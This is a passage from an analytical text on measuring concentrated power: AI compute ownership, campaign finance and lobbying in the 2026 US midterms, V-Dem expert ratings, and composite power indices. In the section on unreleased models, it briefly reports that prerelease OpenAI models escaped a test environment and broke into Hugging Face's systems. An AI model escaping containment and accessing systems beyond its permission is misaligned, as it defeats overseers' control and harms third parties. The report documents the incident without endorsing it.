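When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, both have some power over them. The developer chooses what to compute, and the cloud company chooses whom to serve when the lease ends. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, which protects it from a sudden cutoff but not from losing the next batch of chips to a rival. A developer has less control when a cloud company runs the developer's models for its own customers. Epoch notes that the developer may then be unable to move those chips to research. Including or excluding them can change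 the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 10% to 25%.

Downloadable models also limit the power of leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Epoch's October estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. A government that loses access to a closed model could, if it has the chips, run a downloadable one that matches what it had some months earlier. Nobody can easily take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

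A developer's lead can be measured in months as well as market share. A four-month lead may matter little to a firm automating its paperwork, but a lot in a cyberattack, where the defender has to deal with the newest model immediately. Published models protect against a longer lead only as long as somebody with enough compute keeps publishing new ones.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Market shares based on use, revenue or releases leave out systems that a developer keeps to itself. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, so about half supported work that produced no sales. Epoch also finds that OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month.

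Unreleased models can already affect outsiders. In July 2026, prerelease OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues. The models had no customers or market share then. Research compute is the best available proxy for such systems, but it indicates only how much a developer could be doing, and a better training method can get more capability from the same chips.

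### Who can give the orders

All these figures treat a company or a country as a single player. Epoch's category for China groups companies based there and does not imply that the government owns their chips. Similarly, the American government does not direct the 71% that belongs to five competing companies. Governments can still block exports without controlling how companies use their chips. Tighter American export controls led to a pause in Nvidia's official sales to China, and China similarly cut off gallium exports. The HHI by country is therefore informative about trade restrictions but much less informative about, for example, which models a country's companies train.

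A small group inside a company may decide how its chips are used, as the founders' votes at Anthropic illustrate. At Google, management decides how to divide chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and advertising, and the ownership figures don't show that decision.

An analyst who needs more than a share can list the largest blocks of compute and record who can redirect each one, who can withhold it and how long replacing it would take. For Colossus 1, Anthropic decides what runs there during the lease, SpaceX decides what happens afterwards, and a replacement of that size would have to come from one of the few companies with 300,000 H100s' worth of chips to spare.

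## Measuring the concentration of campaign donations and lobbying

American law requires candidates, political committees and lobbyists to report money they receive or spend. Anyone can download the filings and calculate what share of the money came from a given group of donors. The result depends on which money is included, who is treated as a single donor, and how much of the money has no known source.

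### What the filings record

Federal candidates, parties and committees give the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the names of people who donate more than $200 to them. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. A super PAC, a committee that campaigns without coordinating with any candidate, can accept donations of any size. Super PACs emerged after two court rulings in 2010, according to *Tracking the money* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera analysis.

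The total is harder to establish than the individual donations, because committees give money to one another. According to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025), presidential candidates raised $2.0 billion, congressional candidates $3.8 billion, parties $2.7 billion and political action committees $15.7 billion. These add up to $24.3 billion, but that sum counts a dollar twice if it passes through two committees. The progressive news site Common Dreams puts spending on the 2024 elections at nearly $16 billion. A group that gave $3 billion would account for 12% of the first total and 19% of the second.

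The 2026 totals vary too. The watchdog group OpenSecrets projects $11.9 billion in federal spending once all reports are in (Hamrick, 2026, *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn’t Buy*), but Legum (2026, *$1.4 billion in dark money*) had counted $13.4 billion by about two weeks before election day.

### Who counts as one donor

In *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026*, the New York Times list of donors to federal races in the 2026 cycle, Zdun and Schleifer (2026) report that 20 donors gave $1.954 billion. These donors include companies and nonprofit groups, and the list combines married couples and business partners who gave together. Cameron (2026), in the Newsweek article *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, cites the Times finding but describes the donors as 20 individuals and puts their total at over $2 billion.

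The total for Elon Musk, the largest donor, depends heavily on whether donations through other entities are counted. Cameron reports that Musk had given slightly over $110 million as an individual by mid-October. Including a trust and other entities that he used, the figure is about $445 million.

Some donors cannot be identified because certain nonprofits can give to super PACs or buy advertisements without disclosing who funds them. Legum found $1.4 billion of such "dark money" in the 2026 cycle. Estimates depend heavily on method. OpenSecrets' count for 2026, $1.47 billion, already exceeds its count for all of 2024, but Vandewalker (2026), in *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure*, puts 2024 at $1.9 billion. Vandewalker works for the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for stricter rules. Dark money benefits both parties. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200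 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) traced $197.7 million from such nonprofits to the four main super PACs that work for the two parties in congressional races.

An analyst can handle the missing names as Leech handled unrecorded shareholders, by calculating the share under two extreme assumptions. The ten largest known donors gave just over $1 billion. Their share of Legum's total is about 7% if they gave none of the dark money and about 18% if they secretly gave all of it. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that candidates usually know who gave the dark money, even though the public does not.

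### The rise of the top share

The longest series comes from Adam Bonica, Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal (2013), in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* They ranked donors by how much they gave and calculated the share of donations that came from the top 0.01% of the voting-age population. This share was roughly 10–15% in 1980 and over 40% in 2012, when the group contained about 24,000 people. By comparison, the top 0.01% of households by income received about 5% of all income.

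The New York Times' *Billionaires Are Swaying Elections in All Corners of America* (2026) measures the share of federal contributions that comes from billionaires and their families. Reporters took every American on the Forbes lists of billionaires since 2000, identified their spouses, siblings and children, and matched the names to Federal Election Commission records. In 2024, 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave more than $3 billion, or 19% of all federal contributions. In 2008, the last presidential election before *Citizens United* and related court rulings loosened limits on political spending, the share was 0.3%.

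These two series are not directly comparable. Bonica and his colleagues chose their group by donations, so it always contains the biggest givers. The Times chose its group by wealth, and the number of billionaires grew between 2008 and 2024. The Times also left out donations it couldn't verify and those made through company committees, so its 19% is probably too low.

Donors other than billionaires gave a smaller share of the total in 2024 than in 2008, but they gave more money. In 2008, billionaires gave $16.6 million of an implied total of about $5.5 billion, so nearly all of it came from other donors. In 2024, other donors gave almost $13 billion, which is well over 50% more than in 2008 even after inflation.

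The table gives several versions of the top share for 2026. Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026) quotes CNBC's early October count.

| Donors counted | Amount | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest known donors, mid-October | Over $1.0 billion | $13.4 billion spent | Over 7% |
| 20 largest, early October | $1.2 billion | $9.8 billion raised | 12% |
| 20 largest, mid-October | $1.95 billion | $11.9 billion projected | 16% |
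| 50 largest, late October | $2.77 billion | $11.9 billion projected | 23% |

The last two shares are too low if the same donors kept giving, because they divide donations up to October by a projected total for the whole cycle.

The HHI would be almost useless here because millions of people give, so even an enormous donor has a small share of the total. Musk's 3.7% of the projected total adds only 14 points, and the ten next-largest donors whose amounts Zdun and Schleifer report add another 5, while markets count as unconcentrated below 1,000. A top share describes the concentration of donations better.

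### The 2026 midterms

According to Cameron, OpenSecrets found that 1% of donors provided 98% of the donations to outside groups, which are independent of the candidates' campaigns, and that 100 individuals provided 64% of the money. The biggest donors mostly backed Republicans, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress and a majority of governorships.

Texas was Musk's most expensive disappointment. Cameron (2026), in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence*, reports that he spent over $200 million there and the Republican candidates for senator and governor both lost. Logan Phillips, an election forecaster quoted by Gioino (2026) in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, said Musk's spending gave the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, something to campaign against. Talarico made an ad in front of a wall of televisions showing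 Musk's attack ads, and won by 10 points.

This looks like a clear case of the largest donors supplying a high share of the money without getting the outcome they wanted. But the other donors favored the opposite side.

| Money | Republican side | Democratic side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 largest donors | $1,395 million (71%) | $431 million (22%) |
| 25 largest individual donors to outside groups | $849 million (82%) | $173 million (17%) |
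| All outside spending in congressional races | $1,910 million (52%) | $1,710 million (46%) |

The last two rows come from Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), a website's analysis of FEC filings. The Republican side was far ahead among the top donors but only slightly ahead in total outside spending. The side with more money won 330 of the 366 races that Semblen compared, and 202 of those 330 winners were Democrats.

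That 90% also doesn't show that money wins elections. Two Democratic consultants told Lake (2026), in *Money usually wins elections*, that donors prefer candidates who are already likely to win. One of them, who used to help allocate money for the Democrats' House campaign committee, recalled that it funded races because they were already competitive. Phillips treats outside spending as a poor predictor of results and donations from ordinary people as a good one, but those donations may only reflect a candidate's popularity.

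Dahl's definition of power requires a comparison with what would have happened if the donor had given nothing. If Musk's money raised the Republican's chance in Texas from 5% to 15%, then Dahl's M, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.10, and the candidate would still probably have lost. If the backlash to the money was strong enough to lower the candidate's chance, M was negative. A single election result isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

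Experiments can measure the effect of at least some kinds of campaigning. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. Contact did persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Early contact also persuaded voters, but the effect faded. Few of the experiments tested television advertising, where much of the money goes. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the last $100 million spent in a famous race has very little effect.

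### Access, agendas and primaries

A donor whose candidate loses may still have influence, because donors can affect whom politicians meet, what they discuss and who gets to run.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get more access to officials. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors and described them to the rest only as local constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices were told about the donations. The experiment is strong evidence that donating buys access, but it does not show that the meetings changed any votes.

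Influence over the agenda is harder to observe. Waldman (2026), in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms*, cites a Politico report that consultants were warning Democratic candidates not to talk about regulating AI, for fear that technology companies would suddenly spend millions against them. Waldman, who heads the Brennan Center, says regulation is very popular. A candidate who takes this advice gives the companies no reason to spend, so when the threat works, it doesn't appear in the donation figures filed with the FEC.

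Party cues help voters choose in a general election, but not in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. In the 2022 race for governor of Illinois, the investor Ken Griffin spent $50 million on a Republican who lost the primary to a candidate backed by another billionaire, Richard Uihlein. That candidate then lost to JB Pritzker, a billionaire who spent $152 million of his own money. Billionaires provided 87% of the money in the race, according to The New York Times. Whether big money failed in this race depends on whether the players are individual billionaires or billionaires as a group.

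Money may also have more effect in obscure contests. A candidate for a county school board in California received nearly $100,000 from a charter schools association, eight times what any rival raised, and won. Ballot measures also lack party labels. Technology billionaires spent tens of millions of dollars against a proposed wealth tax in California, and the measure was trailing in the count on the morning after the 2026 election.

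Policies that follow a donation are weaker evidence of the donor's influence than they seem. The hotel owner Robert Bigelow sent $12.3 million to committees that supported Joe Lombardo for governor of Nevada. Lombardo won narrowly and later vetoed two rounds of tenant protections that Bigelow's industry would have disliked. Lombardo, a Republican, might well have vetoed them anyway. If the money mattered, it was probably by helping him win.

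### Political money from the AI industry

Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes corporate spending on elections. Public Citizen also reported that Meta was putting $65 million into state-level committees to oppose lawmakers who wanted to regulate AI, and that Anthropic had pledged $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

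These figures produce three different measures of concentration.

| What counts as a player | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to Leading the Future | 67%, 33% | 5,541 |
| The four AI-industry donors above | 41%, 31%, 16%, 12% | About 3,030 |
| The two sides of the argument about regulation | 87.5%, 12.5% | About 7,810 |

The last row is the most relevant to what Congress does about AI, since the three donors opposed to regulation can push in the same direction without coordinating. It is also the least certain, because it counts a pledge as a donation and covers only the first part of the campaign. In May, The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, reported a further pledge of $100 million from a group aligned with the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

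Counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's would also be questionable, because OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political donations.

The AI industry's campaign spending does not always win elections. One arm of Leading the Future spent about $2.7 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Groups aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI also spent $27 million fighting each other over one congressional seat in Manhattan. *The New Kingmakers*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, reports that supporters of this spending say it gives new industries a voice that older ones have long had. Critics reply that it draws attention away from subjects voters care about more, such as petrol prices and health care. The supporters have a point about fairness between industries, but a retired teacher who wants AI regulated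 has no comparable way to be heard.

### Lobbying

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. The law leaves out anyone whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client, so much strategic advice from former officials never appears. Some organisations may instead use the tax code's definition, which makes their totals look larger because it also covers lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public.

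Organisations reported about $4.4 billion of lobbying spending in 2024, by OpenSecrets' count. The two biggest spenders, the National Association of Realtors (about $86 million) and the US Chamber of Commerce (about $76 million), together accounted for less than 4% of the total. Even if the rest had come from organisations spending $50 million each, which is more than any of them spent, the HHI would be below 120.

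By this measure lobbying is spread very widely, but the spenders have a lot in common. Lee Drutman (2015), in *The Business of America Is Lobbying*, found that business groups spent $34 for every dollar spent by unions and public-interest groups combined, and that 95 of the 100 biggest spenders consistently represented business. Lobbying would be extremely concentrated if business were a single player, but businesses often lobby against each other, as banks and shops do over card fees and hospitals and insurers do. An analyst should therefore group the spenders separately for each issue.

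Spending is also a weak predictor of who wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the resources on each side explained very little about the outcome. One reason is that most attempts to change a policy fail, whoever makes them. Existing policies may already favour whoever was powerful in the past, so the finding doesn't rule out a lasting advantage for the rich.

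AI companies spent little on lobbying until recently. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million, while Meta reported about $24 million. These figures are too old to describe the industry now, but they show that a company's lobbying budget can be far out of proportion to its importance.

### Whose preferences become policy

If money turns into influence, policy should follow the wishes of the rich more closely than everyone else's. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at middle incomes and at the 90th income percentile, recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether the government made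 it within four years.

Gilens and Page found that policies were adopted about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Interest groups also had a substantial effect. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the influence of affluent people and interest groups, the preferences of people with middle incomes made almost no difference.

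J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people wanted the same thing on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. With so few cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

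The two results are compatible because Gilens and Page estimated how the chance of adoption changes with the strength of support, while Branham and colleagues counted who won when majorities disagreed. The groups' preferences are so similar that their effects are hard to separate, so the near-zero estimate for the middle class is less certain than it seems. But a group can win often without having influence. The village on the council's river always got its way because it agreed with the city, and the middle class could be in the same position on the 90% of questions where it agrees with the affluent.

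The 47% is weak evidence that the affluent could not decide outcomes alone. Most proposals fail, so a group that opposes a change usually gets its way. The affluent in these surveys were also the top tenth of earners, not billionaires, and the data end in 2002, eight years before the first super PAC.

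## Using expert ratings of how political power is distributed

Gilens and Page needed almost 1,800 survey questions to estimate the influence of affluent Americans, and few countries have such records. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, instead asks several specialists on each country to judge who holds power there. They answer the same questions on a fixed scale, and a statistical model combines their answers into expert-coded indicators. The newest version of the dataset, v16, appeared in March 2026 and covers the years up to 2025.

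### Three questions about power

V-Dem asks experts whether political power is distributed by socioeconomic position, social group and gender. They answer each question on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Question | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic position | Wealthy people have a "virtual monopoly" | Wealthy people have no more power than average or poor people |
| Social group | One minority group has a lasting monopoly | All groups have "roughly equal political power", or group differences don't matter in politics |
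| Gender | Men have a near-monopoly | Men and women have roughly equal power |

Our World in Data's *Equality of political power across social groups* (2026) gives the full wording of the second question. Social groups can differ by caste, ethnicity, language, race, region or religion. A rating of 1 means that several groups that together form a minority of the population monopolize power, and a rating of 2 means that the groups in power form a majority. A rating of 3 means that every group has some power but some have more, or that the groups take turns in charge.

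At 3, some groups have less power than others, while at 2 or below some are shut out, a difference that a list of shares doesn't show. If each member of Ana's group stood for a social group, the twenty equals would get a 4, so the rating wouldn't show her relative decline. Ben's lasting majority would get a 0. A well-informed expert would also give a 0 if Ben's extra votes belonged to newcomers who obeyed him, a case that the HHI and both voting indices can get wrong.

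### How V-Dem combines the experts' answers

V-Dem aims for at least five experts per country for every question and currently averages 5.1, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem rejects people with close ties to parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some live under repressive governments. Each expert works alone and attaches a confidence level to every answer.

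Two experts can agree on the facts and still give different ratings, because one has stricter standards. With a simple average, a country's score would then depend on which five people V-Dem happened to recruit. The model instead assumes that each country has a true position z on a continuous scale, and that each expert has personal cut-off points between one answer and the next. In simplified form:

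probability that an expert answers k or lower = Φ(γ − βz)

Here γ is the expert's cut-off between k and the next answer up, β is the expert's reliability, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose a country's position is 0.5 and two experts both have a reliability of 1. The strict expert's cut-off between 2 and 3 is 1, and the lenient expert's is 0. The strict expert would answer 2 or lower 69% of the time, and the lenient one 31% of the time. An expert with a reliability of 0 would give the same spread of answers for every country, so their answers would provide no information about a country's position.

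The model can estimate cut-offs only if experts rate some of the same cases. About 600 experts rate more than one country. Many also rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so someone who consistently gives lower ratings than the others probably has stricter standards. V-Dem tested whether experts' personal characteristics predict their ratings, and the only consistent pattern was that experts rate their own country more harshly.

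The resulting scores usually lie between −5 and 5, with 0 close to the average for all countries and years. V-Dem also converts them back to the original scale. For example, a country with a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 3 gets 3.9.

### When a change is larger than the uncertainty

Each score comes with an interval that, according to the model, has a 68% probability of containing the true value. Many readers will expect 95% and so think the scores are more precise than they are. If two independent, equally uncertain scores had the same true value, their intervals would still fail to overlap about one time in six.

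Mostly the same experts score a country from year to year, so the errors in its scores are related. An expert who was too harsh about 2015 was probably too harsh about 2025 as well, and much of that error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. V-Dem publishes the simulated values behind each score, so an analyst can calculate the change in every simulation and count how often the score fell.

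When comparing two years, both scores should come from the same version of the dataset. According to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026), experts join and leave between versions and may revise their old ratings. The difference between scores from two versions therefore mixes changes in the country with changes in the raters and their ratings.

The United States shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America’s standing in recent years* includes V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. The American scores for the first part of the period were:

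| Year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012 | 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The largest rise came in 2007, when Democrats took control of Congress under a Republican president, which probably strengthened the limits on the executive. Pew gives no intervals, so its table doesn't show whether the rise from 0.79 to 0.85 is larger than the uncertainty. The changes between 0.84 and 0.85 are too small to interpret.

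None of these scores measures how power is divided between rich and poor or between social groups. International IDEA's *Beyond Polarized Narratives* (2024), a report by an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, put the United States well below the average for wealthy democracies on social group equality, close to Benin and Brazil. On economic equality, the United States ranked 57th in the world, level with Georgia and Tunisia. A country can therefore have strong courts and elections while some groups have much less power than others.

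### Combining the three ratings

V-Dem merges the three questions into the equal access index, which runs from 0 to 1. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal behind the index as all groups being equally able in practice to participate, hold powerful positions, put issues on the agenda and influence policy. Experts can therefore consider control over the agenda, which voting indices and market shares leave out.

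The method is factor analysis, which estimates one underlying quantity that would explain why the three ratings tend to move together. A rating gets more weight if it shares more of its variation with the others. V-Dem (2026) puts the unshared variation at 57% for gender, 48% for social group and 45% for socioeconomic position. Under the standard formula for such a model, these figures imply weights of roughly 27%, 35% and 38%.

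In the index, a gain in one rating can offset a loss in another. If the wealthy gained political power and the socioeconomic rating fell by one standard deviation, a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations in each of the other two would leave the index almost unchanged. The socioeconomic rating alone is therefore a better measure of whether the rich are gaining power.

### Which ethnic groups hold power

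V-Dem's question about social groups produces one score per country, which doesn't identify the groups in charge. The Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which the political scientists Andreas Wimmer, Lars-Erik Cederman and Brian Min introduced in 2009, identifies which ethnic groups hold power. Specialists list the ethnic groups that matter in a country's national politics, estimate each group's share of the population, and classify its representatives' access to executive power, such as the presidency, the cabinet and senior army posts.

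| Category | Position of the group |
|---|---|
| Monopoly | Holds executive power alone |
| Dominant | Holds executive power, with token members of other groups |
| Senior or junior partner | Shares power, in a larger or smaller role |
| Powerless | Has no representation, but the state doesn't target it |
| Discriminated | The state deliberately keeps it out |

An analyst can use the dataset's population shares to calculate what share of people belong to excluded groups, which the HHI does not measure. For example, if a group with 15% of the population is dominant and two others, with 25% and 60%, are powerless, the excluded share is 85%.

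The categories also help predict rebellion. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Cederman, Wimmer and Min found that groups excluded from state power were more likely to start a rebellion, especially if they had recently lost power. Few measures of influence have passed a comparable test. Still, the dataset records who holds office, and a minister may have little say in decisions.

### Do the ratings follow the mood of the time?

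V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always strict, but a change that all the experts share is much harder to correct for. If they all became gloomier about democracy in the same years, scores would fall even if nothing else had changed. V-Dem's annual screening wouldn't catch this, because it flags experts whose ratings jump when their colleagues' ratings don't.

Most evidence that democracy is declining worldwide comes from expert ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) used indicators that require less judgment, including how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the past decade. To explain the mismatch, they considered whether experts were biased or leaders had switched to subtler methods. They concede that democracy could be declining only in ways that take judgment to detect, but say that existing evidence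 doesn't justify that claim.

V-Dem's researchers replied that the result depends on what one means by democracy, since different measures capture different parts of a political system. Incumbents could keep losing elections at the usual rate while governments put more pressure on judges and broadcasters. They also criticized gaps in Little and Meng's data. To test whether experts had grown more pessimistic, they compared older versions of the V-Dem data with a newer one, and reported no general tendency for experts to revise their scores downwards.

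A separate test, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), supports a view between these two positions. It uses observable indicators to predict three existing democracy indices. It found some backsliding, but starting later and less pronounced than some of the original indices suggested, and at most a modest fall in the average level of democracy. Freedom House's ratings fitted the recent observable indicators particularly badly. In their response to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) note that everyone in the debate agrees that some countries are backsliding.

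This makes a small fall in a worldwide average weak evidence, but it weakens the evidence of a large fall in one country much less when the experts can point to particular events. Ratings of how power is distributed are harder to check than ratings of elections. The number of women in parliament can partly check the ratings of power by gender, but nobody records how often poor people change a policy, and donation shares only describe resources.

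The vignettes could provide a better test. An invented country never changes, so if the same experts rated the same vignettes lower ten years later, their standards would have shifted.

Experts may also infer power from wealth. *Poor and Powerless* (2018), a study of up to 136 countries between 1981 and 2011, found that the rich have more political power than the poor where incomes are more unequal, and that the effect is often strongest in rich democracies. This is plausible, but if experts with little direct evidence of influence assume that the rich run unequal countries, any study that relies on their ratings will partly reflect that assumption.

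### What the ratings would miss about AI companies

Political specialists can consider influence that leaves no public record. For example, they may know which candidates avoid talking about AI regulation for fear of hostile advertising. How much of this knowledge the ratings reflect depends on how each question is worded.

| Change | V-Dem question | Would the rating change? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI companies come to dictate national policy | Power by socioeconomic position | Yes, once experts notice |
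| Power passes from the wealthy in general to ten AI owners | Power by socioeconomic position | Probably not, because the wealthy count as one group |
| A foreign AI company can impose policies on a government | Domestic autonomy of the state | No |
| A government replaces taxes on wages with taxes on AI profits | Main source of state revenue | No |
| The state takes over the leading AI companies | State ownership of the economy | Yes, if the sector is important enough |

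The third row follows from Coppedge and colleagues' instruction that experts ignore restrictions from market forces or transnational corporations when judging whether a state is autonomous. A government could still get the top score even if its tax office and police could not function without a foreign company's models.

The fourth row matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that get their money from AI profits to answer less to their citizens. V-Dem's question about where a state gets its money separates taxes from income such as oil revenue, but it puts taxes on wages and taxes on company profits in the same category, the highest one. A state could therefore stop depending on its workers for revenue without any change in this rating.

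V-Dem does not rate democracy within companies, so it does not measure the power of Anthropic's founders over other shareholders. The Ethnic Power Relations dataset covers only ethnic groups, so it leaves out AI companies and their owners.

Expert ratings can also lag behind events. The next update of Our World in Data's *Equal access to power index* (2026) is expected in March 2027, so ratings for 2026 will appear only then. Experts may also notice a loss of power long after it happens. In the country with the ruler and the AI owner, the workers lose their influence when AI becomes able to replace them, but an expert may see this only when a strike fails.

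Researchers could write new expert-survey questions about AI companies. The AI Power Disparity Index, a proposed measure, already cites V-Dem as a model. One question might ask whether a government could refuse a demand from its main AI supplier, with answers from "never" to "with few consequences" and vignettes to help experts apply the scale consistently. Finding suitable experts would be harder. V-Dem avoids people who depend on powerful actors for money, but many of those who know what an AI company could demand are its employees, investors or largest customers.

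## Combining several measures into one index of power

A composite index is one number built by scaling, weighting and adding several indicators. V-Dem's equal access index combines three ratings of the same kind. Builders of power indices have often attempted the harder task of adding different kinds of quantities, such as steel production and population, or computing capacity and legal authority. These have no common unit, so the builder has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another.

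### The ten steps

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers indices that rank countries, but its ten steps work for any set of players.

| Step | Task |
|---|---|
| 1. Theory | Define the concept, its parts and what counts as an indicator of it |
| 2. Data | Choose indicators and judge their quality |
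| 3. Missing values | Estimate them and record how uncertain the estimates are |
| 4. Structure | Check which indicators move together |
| 5. Scaling | Convert every indicator to a common scale |
| 6. Weighting and adding | Decide how much each indicator counts, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another |
| 7. Sensitivity tests | Change the earlier choices and see whether the results change |
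| 8. Back to the data | Find out which indicators drive the result |
| 9. Links | Compare the index with other measures |
| 10. Presentation | Choose charts and tables that do not mislead |

The OECD advises index builders to start from what they want to measure rather than from the data they have. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products does not measure how well a country innovates. Similarly, an index of power that adds inputs, such as money and chips, to outputs, such as decisions won, measures neither resources nor influence.

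Missing values are a particular problem in data on power. The usual ways of filling gaps assume that the missing values resemble the known ones, at least among similar cases, and no statistical test can detect when this assumption fails. The OECD gives the example of income, which rich households are less likely to report. Secret campaign donations are probably similar, since donors who hide may well give different sums from those who don't.

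Checking the structure of the data can also make an index worse if the builder uses the result to set the weights. Factor analysis, the method V-Dem uses, gives little weight to an indicator that does not move with the others. Suppose wealth, donations and lobbying budgets rise and fall together, while control of the agenda varies independently. The method would treat agenda control as mostly noise, even if it is the only one of the four that reflects influence over decisions.

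### A ranking that flips

Suppose an index scores two players on computing capacity and on access to politicians. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the level of the country's top player on that measure. A chip owner scores 90 on computing capacity and 10 on access, and a trade association scores 45 on both.

| | Compute | Access | Average | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
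| Chip owner | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Trade association | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The chip owner leads if the builder averages the two scores, but the trade association leads if the builder multiplies them. Averaging counts a point of compute the same as a point of access. Multiplying favors balanced scores, so ten more points of access would raise the chip owner's score from 30 to 42, while ten more points of compute would raise it only to 32.

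The right method depends on how the two resources work together. Averaging makes sense if a player can get its way with either one. Multiplying is better if it needs both, because a ruler who needs AI systems to govern can do nothing without them, however loyal the army. But multiplying can also badly understate a player's power. ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs, might own almost no AI compute and so score close to zero, although it can stop production of those chips everywhere.

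A sensitivity test shows that the ranking can depend on whether the builder averages or multiplies the measures. If the builder averages them, the chip owner leads whenever compute has more than 44% of the weight. If the builder multiplies them, using the weights as exponents, the chip owner leads only when compute has more than 68%. Between those two thresholds, the method determines who comes first. A builder who believes the weights are roughly equal should therefore report that the order of these two players is unsettled.

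Scaling can also reverse the ranking. If a third player arrives with twice as much compute as the previous leader, the top of the scale doubles, so the chip owner's compute score falls to 45 and the trade association's to 22.5. Their averages become 27.5 and 33.75, which puts the trade association ahead, although neither has gained or lost anything. This is why the OECD tells index builders to examine extreme values, which can become unintended benchmarks. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, since halving both compute scores reduces both products by the same proportion.

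### Money as power

The Material Power Index avoids weights altogether by using one resource. The political scientists Jeffrey Winters and Benjamin Page introduced it in 2009, and Winters explained it for a wider audience in The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011). The formula is a ratio:

MPI = average income (or wealth) of a group / average income (or wealth) of the bottom 90%

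| Group of Americans | MPI |
|---|---|
| Bottom 90%, on average | 1 |
| Just above the 90th income percentile | 4 to 7 |
| The least rich of those Winters calls oligarchs | 125 to 200 |
| The very top, by income | Just over 10,000 |
| The very top, by wealth | 30,000 |
| The very top, by wealth without home equity | 50,000 |

These ratios compare amounts of money. Reading them as ratios of power assumes that every dollar buys the same influence, whoever spends it. Winters does not believe this. He writes that there is "no precise algorithm" for turning financial power into political power, and that someone with a billion dollars to spend on politics may not be a thousand times as powerful as someone with a million. If influence grew in proportion to the square root of money, an MPI of 10,000 would mean 100 times the influence of an average person. Nobody knows whether a square-root relationship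 is closer to the truth than a linear one.

The rate of conversion can also change while the ratio stays the same. HuffPost's *Oligarchy and Democracy in America* argues that the Supreme Court made it easier to turn money into influence when it removed limits on campaign funds. The same fortune then buys more influence, but the index doesn't change.

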